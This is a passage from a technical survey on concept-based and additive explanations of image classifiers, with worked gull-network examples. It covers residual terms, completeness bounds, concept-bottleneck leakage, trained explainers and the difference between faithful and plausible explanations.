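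| Term | Coefficient | *q* · *z* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Sea | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.2 |
| Bias | | | −1.0 |
| **Logit** | | | **3.7** |

The sum is exact for any vectors, even random ones, because the residual includes whatever they miss. The residual can also be small on one photograph by chance. If the bird's head were hidden and its wings spread, with activations of 0, 3 and 3, the residual would contribute −1.2 and the bird would contribute 2.7.

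A concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. Adding "head", with the vector (1, 0, 0), removes the residual. The coefficients of "bird" and "head" are then both 0.83. On the original photograph, "bird" now contributes 1.83 instead of 3.3, and "head" contributes 1.67.

Zhou and colleagues add concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that shortens the residual most. They allow only positive coefficients because they consider negated concepts harder to understand. As a result, evidence against a class can end up in the residual even when the dictionary contains the matching concept. For example, the duck's weight vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.7). With "head", "wing" and "water" in the dictionary, the method would use only "head" and "water" and leave the wing's −0.5 in the residual.

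The residual is large in real networks, averaging 65.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. For one image of a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for 21 per cent, "palm" for 8 per cent, and "tail", "sheep" and three other concepts for smaller shares, which left 46 per cent unexplained. Zhou and colleagues note that even a very large dictionary of concepts might not eliminate the residual, since a network can use visual features that match no human concept.

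### Concepts found by factorising activations

Instead of starting from a dictionary, an algorithm can look for directions that recur in the activations, and people can name them afterwards by looking at the images in which they are strongest. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use a method called ICE as their main example. It stacks the activations from many images into a matrix, with one row per position and one column per filter, and approximates the matrix by the product of two smaller ones:

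*Z* ≈ *V* × *U*

Each row of *U* is a concept's direction, and each row of *V* gives the amount of each concept at one position. All entries are non-negative. To explain a new image, ICE keeps *U* fixed and finds the concept amounts that best fit that image. A concept's contribution is its average amount over the positions, *v*ᵢ, times the class's weight for it, *u*ᵢ · *w*.

If the method found the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the gull network, the best amounts for the photograph would be 2.2 and 3. The contributions would be 2.2 × 1.5 = 3.3 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, as before, but there would be no residual term. With the bias, they would add up to 3.5 instead of 3.7.

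Multiplying the amounts by the directions gives reconstructed activations of (1.76, 1.32, 3) instead of the original (2, 1, 3), and the gull head's logit for the reconstructed activations is 3.5. The explanation is therefore exact for a network that reconstructs the activations before passing them to its head. It describes the original network only to the extent that the two networks agree.

### Bounding the mismatch

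Kůr and colleagues treat such methods as autoencoders. An encoder turns activations into concept amounts, and a decoder turns the amounts back into activations. They define four errors, each a root mean square over a set of images:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the decoded ones.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the original logit and the reconstructed network's logit.
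- Additivity error is the difference between the reconstructed network's logit and the sum of the contributions plus the baseline output.
- Attribution error is the difference between the original logit and that same sum.

The path from the original logit to the sum runs through the reconstructed logit, so

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The fidelity error has its own bound. Let *L* be the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in its input. Then

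fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

For a linear head on pooled activations, *L* is the length of the class's weight vector, which is 1.63 for the gull. The reconstruction differs from the activations by (0.24, −0.32, 0), a distance of 0.4, so the logit can be off by at most 0.65. The actual error is only 0.2 because the difference doesn't point in the direction that changes the gull logit most.

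The additivity error is zero when the decoder and head together compute a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept amounts. A linear decoder followed by a linear head meets this condition, even if the encoder is nonlinear. Insertion, removal and gradient times activation then agree, as they do for any linear head.

If the decoder or the head bends, the bound uses its curvature. Let *M* be the most that the slope can change per unit of distance in the space of concept amounts, and *C* the list of amounts for an image. Then

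additivity error ≤ *M* × √(average of |*C*|⁴)

The proof replaces the curved function with a linear approximation, which changes the output by at most *Md*²/2 over a distance *d*. It does this twice, once for the whole output and once for the separate contributions, so the two errors add up to at most *Md*², where *d* = |*C*|. Taking the root mean square of *d*² gives the square root in the formula.

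### How loose the bounds are on a ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 25,000 images for each of three random seeds. They fitted five kinds of autoencoder on half of the images, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts, and measured the errors on the other half. Four kinds had linear decoders: principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative factorisation, *k*-means clustering and a sparse autoencoder. The fifth had a nonlinear decoder. The concepts came either from the last feature maps or from the 2,048 pooled activations.

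| Bound | Measured error as a share of the bound |
|---|---|
| Fidelity, concepts from pooled activations | 25 to 27% |
| Fidelity, concepts from feature maps | 9 to 11% |
| Attribution, linear decoders | 100% |
| Attribution, nonlinear decoder | 0.1 to 0.4% |

The fidelity bound was loose for two reasons. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions the head is not very sensitive to, which accounts for a factor of about 0.26. Errors at the 49 feature-map positions also partly cancelled when the head averaged them, which accounts for another factor of about 0.38.

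The 100 per cent in the third row does not mean that the attribution error is small. With linear decoders, the contributions added up to the reconstructed logit with an additivity error below 0.00002, but the reconstructed logit was off by about 6 from the original network's score for the predicted class. The bound is tight because the fidelity error makes up all of the attribution error. Replacing the head with a newly fitted one reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent, which suggests that most of the missing information was lost in the concept amounts rather than in the head.

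For the nonlinear decoder, the bound was about 1,700 to 2,700, while the actual errors were below 10. The theorem also may not apply here, because the decoder contains ReLUs, whose slope jumps at the bend, and no finite *M* exists if any of them switch on or off in the relevant range. Kůr and colleagues estimated *M* from pairs of nearby points, which makes the estimate depend on how close together the points are. The measured additivity errors don't depend on *M*. With 50 concepts, they were 2.4 to 3.5 for insertion and 4.2 to 4.5 for removal, but below 0.1 for gradient times activation. This fits the identity for ReLU heads, in which the gradient rule's sum differs from the logit only by bias terms.

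Using more concepts lowered the fidelity error but didn't necessarily improve the explanation. The attribution error for insertion stayed nearly constant. The attribution error for removal fell below the fidelity error because the additivity error happened to cancel part of the fidelity error.

### Keeping the remainder as a term

Discovered concepts can also leave a residual. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept as a subspace that can span several directions. It groups activation vectors that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group, then uses PCA to find each group's main directions. The residual is the subspace orthogonal to all the concepts.

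This lets us split any activation vector *z* into one piece per concept plus a residual piece. A concept's contribution is its piece times *w*. The pieces add up to *z*, so the contributions add up to the logit minus the bias. In Kůr and colleagues' terms, the reconstruction is perfect and all four errors are zero, as long as the sum includes the residual.

MCD splits the activations, whereas *Interpretable Basis Decomposition* splits the weights. For the gull photograph, both methods give the same results with "bird" and "sea", because those vectors are at right angles. The results differ when the list includes "head", because its vector overlaps with that of "bird". Splitting the weights gave 1.83 for "bird" and 1.67 for "head", while splitting the activations gives 2.5 and 1.0. Both pairs add up to 3.5.

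The sign of a multi-dimensional concept's contribution can change between images, even in a linear head with a zero baseline. Suppose "bird" covers both the head filter and the wing filter. Its contribution to the duck logit is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 in the original photograph. In the photograph where the head is hidden and the wings are spread, it is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The contribution depends on how much the bird looks like a duck, as well as how strongly the network detects a bird.

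Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score for a class, 1 − |*w*⊥|²/|*w*|², where *w*⊥ is the part of the weight vector that lies in the residual subspace. For the gull example, with the concepts "bird" and "sea", the score is 1 − 0.25/2.66 = 0.91. In their experiments, they added concepts until the score reached 0.5, which left half of the weight vector's squared length in the residual subspace. The score depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure how much the residual matters for a given image.

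On one photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to be windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. All five contributed positively to the logit, and the first two dominated it. Only the residual, which covered mainly the background, contributed negatively. Without the residual, the explanation would have shown no evidence against "police van".

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) says that people can find MCD's concepts hard to understand. It introduces a successor, HU-MCD, which starts from image segments produced by SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and counts a cluster as a concept if it has more than 50 segments (given in the supplement). HU-MCD keeps the completeness relation, and Grobrügge and colleagues report that it gave more precise and reliable explanations than existing methods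 in experiments that included studies with people. However, Vielhaben and colleagues had criticised an earlier method for taking its segments from outside the network, since such segments need not be meaningful to the network. The same objection applies to SAM's segments, and completeness doesn't answer it, because the sum is exact for any choice of subspaces.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

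A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that are named before training. Its first part learns from human-annotated images to predict a score for each concept on a list, such as "curved beak". Its second part predicts the class from these scores. If the second part is a single linear layer, the sum over concepts has no residual.

The unnamed information can instead end up inside the named terms, which is usually called leakage. Suppose every gull and every duck has a visible wing, so the true value of "wing" is always 1. If the model's score is 0.9 for gull wings and 0.7 for duck wings, the last layer can use that score to separate the two birds, even though having a wing doesn't distinguish them.

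*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept itself doesn't, from leakage between concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures task leakage with

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *c* is the concept's true value, *ĉ* is its score and *y* is the class. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and *H*(*y*) is the initial uncertainty about the class. In the wing example, with gulls and ducks equally common, the true value carries no information and the score carries all of it, so the leakage is 1.

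A model can have low task leakage without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures on one seed and found task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more-flexible versions, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth has low leakage because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. CUB, the standard benchmark for these models, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Classifiers given people's annotations of 112 concepts in each photograph identified the species correctly at most 37.5 per cent of the time. A bottleneck model trained on the same kind of annotations reached 58 per cent. Training on the usual labels, which are identical for all photographs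 of a species, raised this to 73 per cent. The 37.5 per cent isn't a strict ceiling, because one person annotated each photograph and made mistakes, and the model's concept scores can fall between yes and no.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score could depend on. They trained the models only to predict concepts, then fitted a linear layer to the scores.

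| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

They conclude that most of the class information in the scores comes from outside a local patch. But the smallest patches support far less accuracy than the true annotations do, so part of the drop must come from those models also losing information about the concepts themselves.

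Even local scores often depended on the wrong part. With species-level labels, the 33-pixel model's strongest activation fell near the right spot for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The model used the head, which is distinctive for a species, to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. A bar labelled "wing colour" in its explanation could therefore reflect the head's appearance. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this also undermines manual corrections. Someone who looks at the wing and changes the wing score changes a number that the last layer has learned to treat as evidence about the species.

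The concept embedding model, one of the more flexible designs, gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts the class from the vectors. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the bird, the scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, just 0.017 more than when they blurred a random place. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases.

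The remedies all have drawbacks or limits. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 removes gradations like the 0.9 and 0.7 above, but with species-level labels it lowered the accuracy of recovering species from the standard bottleneck's scores by only 0.6 points, because the pattern of yes and no answers is enough to identify a species. Training the 33-pixel model on the concepts alone, instead of on concepts and species together, raised its concept accuracy from 71 to 90 per cent but lowered its species accuracy from 55 to 43 per cent. Training on labels for each photograph instead of each species made location accuracy more even between body and head concepts. The share of strongest activations near the right spot rose from 18 to 46 per cent for body concepts but fell from 80 to 59 per cent for head concepts, and species accuracy fell from 43 to 25 per cent.

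*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead restricts which concepts can influence which classes, and reports that this reduces leakage. The restriction blocks irrelevant concepts, but a permitted "wing" score could still carry information about the head. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is too short to determine the class. They ask only that researchers identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

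## Fitting an additive explainer to a trained network

The concept methods above take their weights from the network's own head or from its gradients. Chen and colleagues, whose animal-part and face-attribute explanations came up earlier, instead train a second network, the explainer, to supply weights that make the contributions add up to nearly the original CNN's logit. But many different sets of contributions add up to nearly the same logit, so matching it doesn't determine which set the explainer will learn.

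### How the explainer works

Each explainer covers one output of the CNN, such as the logit for "bird" or "attractive". For each image, the procedure is as follows:

1. The CNN computes its logit *ŷ* and a value *y*ᵢ for each concept. In the animal experiment, a concept is a filter in the last convolutional layer, and its value is the sum of its activations over the feature map. In the face experiment, a concept is another attribute, and its value is the CNN's score for it.
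2. The explainer takes the CNN's last feature maps as input and outputs a weight αᵢ for each concept.
3. Each concept's contribution is αᵢ*y*ᵢ. The contributions and a constant *b*, which is the same for all images, approximate the logit: *ŷ* ≈ *b* + Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ
4. Training adjusts the explainer and *b* to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

Training the explainer needs no human labels for the images, because the target is the CNN's own output, even when that output is wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid labels because labels would push the explainer towards human judgements and away from what the CNN does.

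The weights can differ between images. A CNN might classify a standing bird mainly by its head and a flying bird more by its wings. In a classification head with ReLUs, the slopes change from image to image. The explainer that computes the weights is a 152-layer residual network, far deeper than the AlexNet and VGG networks it explains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is itself a black box, but argue that the additive form keeps the explanation transparent.

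### One equation and *n* unknowns

In the gull example, the activations are 2, 1 and 3, the constant is −1.0 and the logit is 3.7. The explainer's weights therefore have to satisfy a single equation:

2α₁ + α₂ + 3α₃ = 4.7

Infinitely many sets of weights do, including these four:

| Weights for head, wing, water | Contributions | Distinguishing property |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.0, 0.5, 1.2 | The network's actual weights |
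| 2.35, 0, 0 | 4.7, 0, 0 | Head gets all the credit |
| 0, 0, 1.57 | 0, 0, 4.7 | Smallest sum of absolute weights |
| 0.67, 0.34, 1.01 | 1.34, 0.34, 3.02 | Smallest sum of squared weights |

More photographs don't resolve this, because each one adds one equation and three new weights. If the weights had to be the same for every photograph, four photographs with sufficiently different activations would determine the three weights and the constant.

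The explainer does have to compute its weights by a rule that works on new images, but this isn't much of a restriction. For example, it could set the wing and water weights to zero and use

head weight = 1.5 + (0.5 × wing activation + 0.4 × water activation) / head activation

This gives 2.35 on the example photograph and the exact logit on every photograph where the head filter responds. A close match on unseen images is therefore no evidence that the contributions are right.

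*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to criticise a similar model for tabular data. In that model, a network outputs one weight per feature, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the features. If the true function is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, then at *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 4 the weights 7 and 0 give the correct answer of 14, as do the true weights 1 and 3.

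In practice, Chen and colleagues found that explainers trained only to match the output usually relied on very few of the 256 or 512 filters and ignored most of those that responded strongly. They call this problem biased interpretation. As evidence, they plot the filters' contributions but don't report how many filters the explainers used.

They compare the problem to overfitting and suggest that the explainer has too many parameters. The comparison is only partly right, because an overfitted model does badly on new data, whereas the head-only rule above would do perfectly.

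Hammer and colleagues add that a common penalty on the sum of absolute weights makes the collapse onto one feature worse. In their example, the true weights add up to 4 and the false ones to 7, so the penalty is lower for the true weights. But weights of 0 and 3.5 would have a lower penalty than either, so their general point stands. Such a penalty gives all the credit to whichever feature has the largest value on that input, which is water in the gull example. The explainer's training loss has no such penalty, so something else must cause the explainer to concentrate on a few filters.

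### A prior based on slopes

To prevent biased interpretations, Chen and colleagues calculate a rough "prior weight" *w*ᵢ for each concept and add a second loss that pulls the explainer's weights towards these values. For a filter, the prior weight is proportional to the slope of the logit with respect to the filter's activations, averaged over the feature map.

The face attributes need a different calculation, because the CNN doesn't compute "attractive" from its score for "goatee". It computes both from a shared layer of 4,096 activations, *x*. The prior weight compares how much the two scores change when *x* moves a little in the direction that raises the concept's score fastest:

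*w*ᵢ = Δ*ŷ* / Δ*y*ᵢ = (∂*ŷ*/∂*x* · ∂*y*ᵢ/∂*x*) / |∂*y*ᵢ/∂*x*|²

If the move raises "goatee" by 0.1 and lowers "attractive" by 0.05, the prior weight for "goatee" is −0.5. This weight measures how much the two attributes share features, and the "goatee" score need not affect the "attractive" score.

The second loss compares only the proportions within the two weight vectors. In the face experiment, it scales both vectors to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them. In the animal experiment, which forces the weights to be positive, it scales each vector to sum to 1 and uses cross-entropy. The prior therefore guides the ratios between the weights, and matching the logit sets their overall size.

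If the explainer followed the ratios exactly, the only unknown would be a scale factor *s*, with αᵢ = *s* × *w*ᵢ. In the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, both slopes are 1, so the unscaled contributions are 2 and 1. They must add up to the output of 1, so *s* is 1/3 and the contributions are 0.67 and 0.33, the same as for integrated gradients. In min(1, *a* + *b*), with both activations at 1, the sum is 2, which is above the threshold, so both slopes are zero. The prior then gives no ratio, even though the unit's output depends entirely on the two filters.

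Chen and colleagues describe the prior weights as inaccurate and reduce their influence during training. At epoch *t*, they divide the starting strength of the prior loss by √*t*, where an epoch is one full pass through the training images. They intend the prior to steer the explainer away from biased solutions early on, and the matching loss to take over later.

### The network or the prior?

The prior probably determines most of the split between concepts. The matching loss constrains only the total, so it doesn't correct the individual terms once the total is right.

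Suppose the prior leads the gull explainer to weights of 1, 1 and 0.4, which puts the wing weight at twice its true value of 0.5. The contributions are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.2, for a total of 4.2 instead of 4.7. The smallest change that closes the gap makes the weights 1.07, 1.04 and 0.51. The match is now exact, but the wing's contribution has moved from 1.0 to 1.04, further from the true 0.5. (A real explainer changes its weights indirectly, through parameters shared by all images, so its path would be less tidy.)

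The prior also fades slowly. In the face experiment its starting strength was 3,000, so after 100 epochs it would still be 300. At that strength, weights with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the prior weights add 60 to the loss. As far as the published figures allow an estimate, the finished explainers' squared error in matching the logit averages less than 0.1. Unless training ran for a very long time, the prior loss would still have far outweighed the matching loss.

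The prior weights come from the CNN's own slopes, so the explanation isn't arbitrary. Including the prior in training also brought the explainer's contributions closer to the results of removing one part's filters at a time. But it is unclear what the explainer adds to gradient times activation, which needs no training. For a ReLU head, gradient times activation, summed over the filters, differs from the logit only by the head's bias terms. The explainer spreads this difference over the filters, and the CNN's output alone doesn't determine how it should be divided.

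Training an explainer may smooth out errors in the attributions it learns from. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes explainers trained on noisy attribution estimates from random sampling. The random errors tend to average out over many examples, so such an explainer can become more accurate than its training estimates. Chen and colleagues' explainer could smooth erratic slopes in the same way, but it couldn't correct an error that affects all the slopes alike, such as the zero slopes of a saturated unit.

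### How closely the sums match the logit

Chen and colleagues compare the original CNN's accuracy with the accuracy of classifying by the explainer's sum. They also report the entropy of the explainer's error, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, so lower entropy means smaller errors. The last two columns show the error's standard deviation as a share of the logit's. This share equals *e* raised to the power of the error's entropy minus the logit's entropy, if the published entropies use natural logarithms.

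| CNN or attribute | CNN accuracy | Explainer accuracy | Error with prior | Error without prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, AlexNet | 93.9% | 92.6% | 6% | 13% |
| Animals, VGG-M | 94.2% | 93.6% | 11% | 27% |
| Animals, VGG-S | 95.5% | 95.4% | 14% | 19% |
| Animals, VGG-16 | 95.4% | 95.6% | 7% | 9% |
| "Attractive" | 81.5% | 76.8% | 64% | 54% |
| "Heavy makeup" | 92.3% | 90.0% | 47% | 27% |
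| "Male" | 98.7% | 97.8% | 20% | 18% |
| "Young" | 88.3% | 85.0% | 52% | 53% |
| **Average of the four attributes** | **90.2%** | **87.4%** | **42%** | **35%** |

The sums are close to the logit for animals, but for faces they are much less close than the accuracies suggest, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. The "attractive" explainer loses under five points of accuracy, but its typical error is almost two-thirds as large as the logit's variation between photographs. Contributions such as "no gray hair" therefore add up to a score that can be quite far from the CNN's. The VGG-16 explainer is slightly more accurate than the CNN it explains, which is also a small mismatch, because the two must have disagreed on some images.

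Chen and colleagues write that the prior made the match slightly worse. In their results, this is true for faces on average, where the entropy rose from −0.43 to −0.24, but the prior improved the match for all four animal networks. An extra loss can't improve the best possible match on the training images, so the prior must have made the explainer easier to train or helped it on new images.

They interpret the remaining error as information that the chosen concepts can't represent, but it also depends on how well the explainer learned to compute its weights. Their interpretation would follow if the weights were fixed. Because the weights can take any value on each image, a single concept with a nonzero value is enough to match any logit, as the head was in the gull example.

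### Making images share their weights

The decision tree of Zhang and colleagues, whose part-labelled filters came up in the previous section, leaves much less freedom. It starts with one linear formula for each training image of the target class, using that image's own slopes as weights. It then repeatedly merges two groups of images into one:

- The new group gets the direction of weights with the highest average cosine similarity to its images' slopes.
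- A fitting step chooses which filters to keep, and a constant, so that the formula comes close to the logits of all the images in the group. A penalty discourages keeping many filters.
- The algorithm chooses merges by an objective that rewards separating the target class from other images and penalises the number of groups. It stops when no merge improves the objective.

To explain a new image, the method follows the tree from the top down, choosing at each level the group whose weights are closest in direction to the image's slopes. Higher levels have fewer groups and so give simpler explanations.

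Fitting the logits can remove a filter from a group's formula, but it can't freely move credit between filters. Zhang and colleagues argue that their tree therefore reflects the CNN more directly than a second model trained to imitate its outputs.

For a VGG-16 trained to recognise birds, the results at different levels were:

| Level of the tree | Groups | Accuracy | Average error, as a share of the range of scores |
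|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | | 96.5% | |
| 2nd | 5 | 91.5% | 7.5% |
| 5th | 32 | 92.2% | 9.9% |
| 10th | 64 | 88.3% | 10.1% |
| 50th | 230 | 88.6% | 8.7% |
| 100th | 430 | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Leaves | one per training image | 85.3% | 0% |

The error rises between five and 64 groups before it falls, so adding groups does not always improve the match. The error reaches zero at the leaves only because each bird photograph there has its own formula. Accuracy is lowest at the leaves because the tree contains only bird photographs, so an image of something else has to use the formula of the bird photograph with the most similar slopes.

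Other networks lost less accuracy. For a VGG-M on the same birds, the second level had an error of 3.6 per cent and an accuracy of 97.2 per cent, slightly above the CNN's 96.0.

The low overlaps in the previous section showed that a group's formula can match the output fairly well but divide it differently than an image's own slopes would. Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation, partly because each group leaves out filters considered insignificant.

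### One curve per feature

Global additive distillation goes further and uses the same explanation for every input. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit a sum of curves to a network's logits:

*ŷ* ≈ *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + … + *h*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each curve *h*ᵢ gives a feature's contribution at every value the feature can take. Since the curve is the same for every input, thousands of inputs jointly determine its shape, and the head-only solution is no longer available.

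The experiments used tabular data, but the same kind of curve could take filter activations as input. In one experiment, the researchers added 1 to the recorded number of bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. The humidity curve fitted to the new network showed a matching bump. In another, they fitted curves to a small, inaccurate network and a large, accurate one trained on the same data. The two sets of curves differed, which suggests that the method describes the network rather than the data.

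Fixed curves can't represent interactions, so part of each interaction ends up in the separate curves and the rest becomes error. On artificial data without interactions, the curves' typical error in matching a large network was 0.07 to 0.08. Adding three interactions raised it to 0.35.

How much of an interaction enters the curves depends on the data. If *x*₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product *x*₁*x*₂ averages to zero for every value of *x*₂, so it adds nothing to the *x*₂ curve. Another interaction in the experiment, |*x*₃| raised to the power 2|*x*₄|, averages over *x*₃ to 1/(2|*x*₄| + 1), which adds a peak to the *x*₄ curve.

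*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of this work, makes the general point that a function with interactions has no unique additive explanation, and that a purely additive function doesn't either if its components are correlated. For example, if heads and wings always appeared together in the same proportions, no amount of such data could separate their curves.

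In these comparisons, distilled curves usually predicted the network's output better than other global additive explanations, as expected, since they are trained to predict it. Explanations with interaction terms tended to be more accurate still, but machine-learning practitioners in a user study were better able to use the additive ones.

### What later methods changed

More recent work often keeps the additive form but constrains the terms. Hammer and colleagues require the weights chosen for one input to also predict the model's output at nearby inputs. In the gull photograph, raising the wing activation from 1 to 2 would raise the logit from 3.7 to 4.2. The weights 2.35, 0 and 0 would predict no change, so training would penalise them.

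In a test where two features had known effects of 0.667 and 0.905, the original tabular model gave them weights of −0.005 and 0.009, and its predictions came instead from a constant term that varied with the input. With the extra requirement, the weights were 0.656 and 0.913. The mean squared errors were almost the same, at 0.0115 and 0.0118, so prediction error alone would not have shown which model had the right weights. Hammer and colleagues say that their method guarantees faithful explanations, but it ties the weights to local slopes and so has the same limitation at a saturated unit.

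*NIMO* (2025) takes another approach and doesn't allow a feature to influence its own weight:

*f*(*x*) = β₀ + Σ *x*ⱼβⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ(all features except *x*ⱼ))

The correction *g*ⱼ is zero when all the other features are zero, which is their average value in centred data. This rules out the head-only solution, in which the head weight depends on the head activation. The coefficient βⱼ is then the effect of feature *j* when the other features are at their averages.

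The terms for a single input can still vary. In the gull network, adding 0.25 × wing to the head weight and subtracting 0.25 × head from the wing weight leaves every logit unchanged. On the example photograph, this raises the head's contribution from 3.0 to 3.5 and lowers the wing's from 0.5 to 0. Ruling this out would require a further preference, such as one for small corrections.

*LiD-GLM* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a model that adds a nonlinear correction to a linear formula, since the correction can absorb or cancel the linear effects. The method limits how quickly the correction can vary and, after training, moves any part of the correction that a linear function could express into the linear weights.

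To explain an existing CNN, Shah and colleagues run each image through it more times than there are weights to fit, so their regression has enough equations.

Trained explainers can also encode the class in their choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train one network to select important features and another to predict the class from the selection. For example, the first network could select a patch in the left corner for every gull and one in the right corner for every duck, and the second could then tell the classes apart by the patch's position alone. The remedy is to use a predictor that estimates the class from any subset of the input, so that it doesn't adapt to one selector's choices.

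Another option is to avoid a separate explainer. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes a shift from approximating black-box models to building models that people can read directly. For example, *Show and Tell* (2025) classifies images with a sparse linear layer over concept scores. The layer's weights are the same for every image and its sum is exact, but the scores may still be affected by the leakage described in the previous section.

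*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) takes a trained network's logit, subtracts its value at a baseline where the prediction is highly uncertain, and uses the last layer's weights to express the difference in terms of learned concept directions. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) finds concepts by factorising activations, then divides the difference between two classes' logits among them.

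*FaCT* (2025) is the closest in form to Chen and colleagues' explainer. Its logit is a sum of concept activations with weights that depend on the image, but the network being explained computes these weights as part of its prediction, so the sum is exact without fitting.

The way a prediction is split into contributions can depend on how the network is built. A network that multiplies two activations, *a* and *b*, can treat *b* as the weight of *a* or *a* as the weight of *b*. Both versions compute the same output, but the first assigns all of it to *a* and the second to *b*.

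## Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

Suppose a second gull network has the same three filters, but its training photographs nearly always showed gulls at sea. Its gull weights are 0.1 for the head filter, 0 for the wing filter and 1.5 for the water filter, and its bias is −1.0 as before. On the example photograph, where the activations are 2, 1 and 3, the contributions are 0.2, 0 and 4.5. They add up to 4.7, so the logit is 3.7, the same as in the original network. A birdwatcher would probably find the original network's contributions of 3.0, 0.5 and 1.2 more sensible, but they would be an incorrect explanation of the second network's prediction.

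### Two properties, four combinations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often mix up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to image classifiers. The two gull networks give all four combinations:

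| Network | Contributions reported for head, wing, water | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 0.5, 1.2 | yes | yes |
| Second, which relies on water | 3.0, 0.5, 1.2 | yes | no |
| Second, which relies on water | 0.2, 0, 4.5 | no | yes |
| Original | 0.2, 0, 4.5 | no | no |

Every row adds up to 4.7, but setting the water activation to zero lowers the logit by 1.2 in the original network and by 4.5 in the second.

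Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the second row may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The third row looks bad but is more useful, because the network's owner learns from it that the network may not recognise a gull in a car park.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain a classifier that told horses from cars. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other, so the classifier could use it as evidence. Someone who judged the heatmap by its plausibility would have rejected it, because a watermark is not a plausible reason to see a horse.

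### Is faithfulness a matter of degree?

Researchers often refute a method by finding one case in which its explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for criteria that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given use. A method might be faithful enough only for some models, tasks or regions of the input space.

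The argument applies when the head has hidden layers or the explanation has to cover the whole network. The exception is an explanation of only a linear head on pooled activations, for which the contributions are exact.

Grading also requires a scale, and different scales can disagree. Here are two imperfect explanations of the original gull network:

| | Head | Wing | Water | Total error | Order of the features |
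|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | | |
| Explanation A | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | correct |
| Explanation B | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | wing and water swapped |

B is closer to the true values, but A has the right ranking. In practice the true values are unknown, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness therefore vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

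One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But the two versions of the multiplying network in the previous section make the same predictions through different steps. Their explanations may differ if "reasoning" means the steps a network takes, but not if it means the function the network computes.

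### What localisation scores and ratings measure

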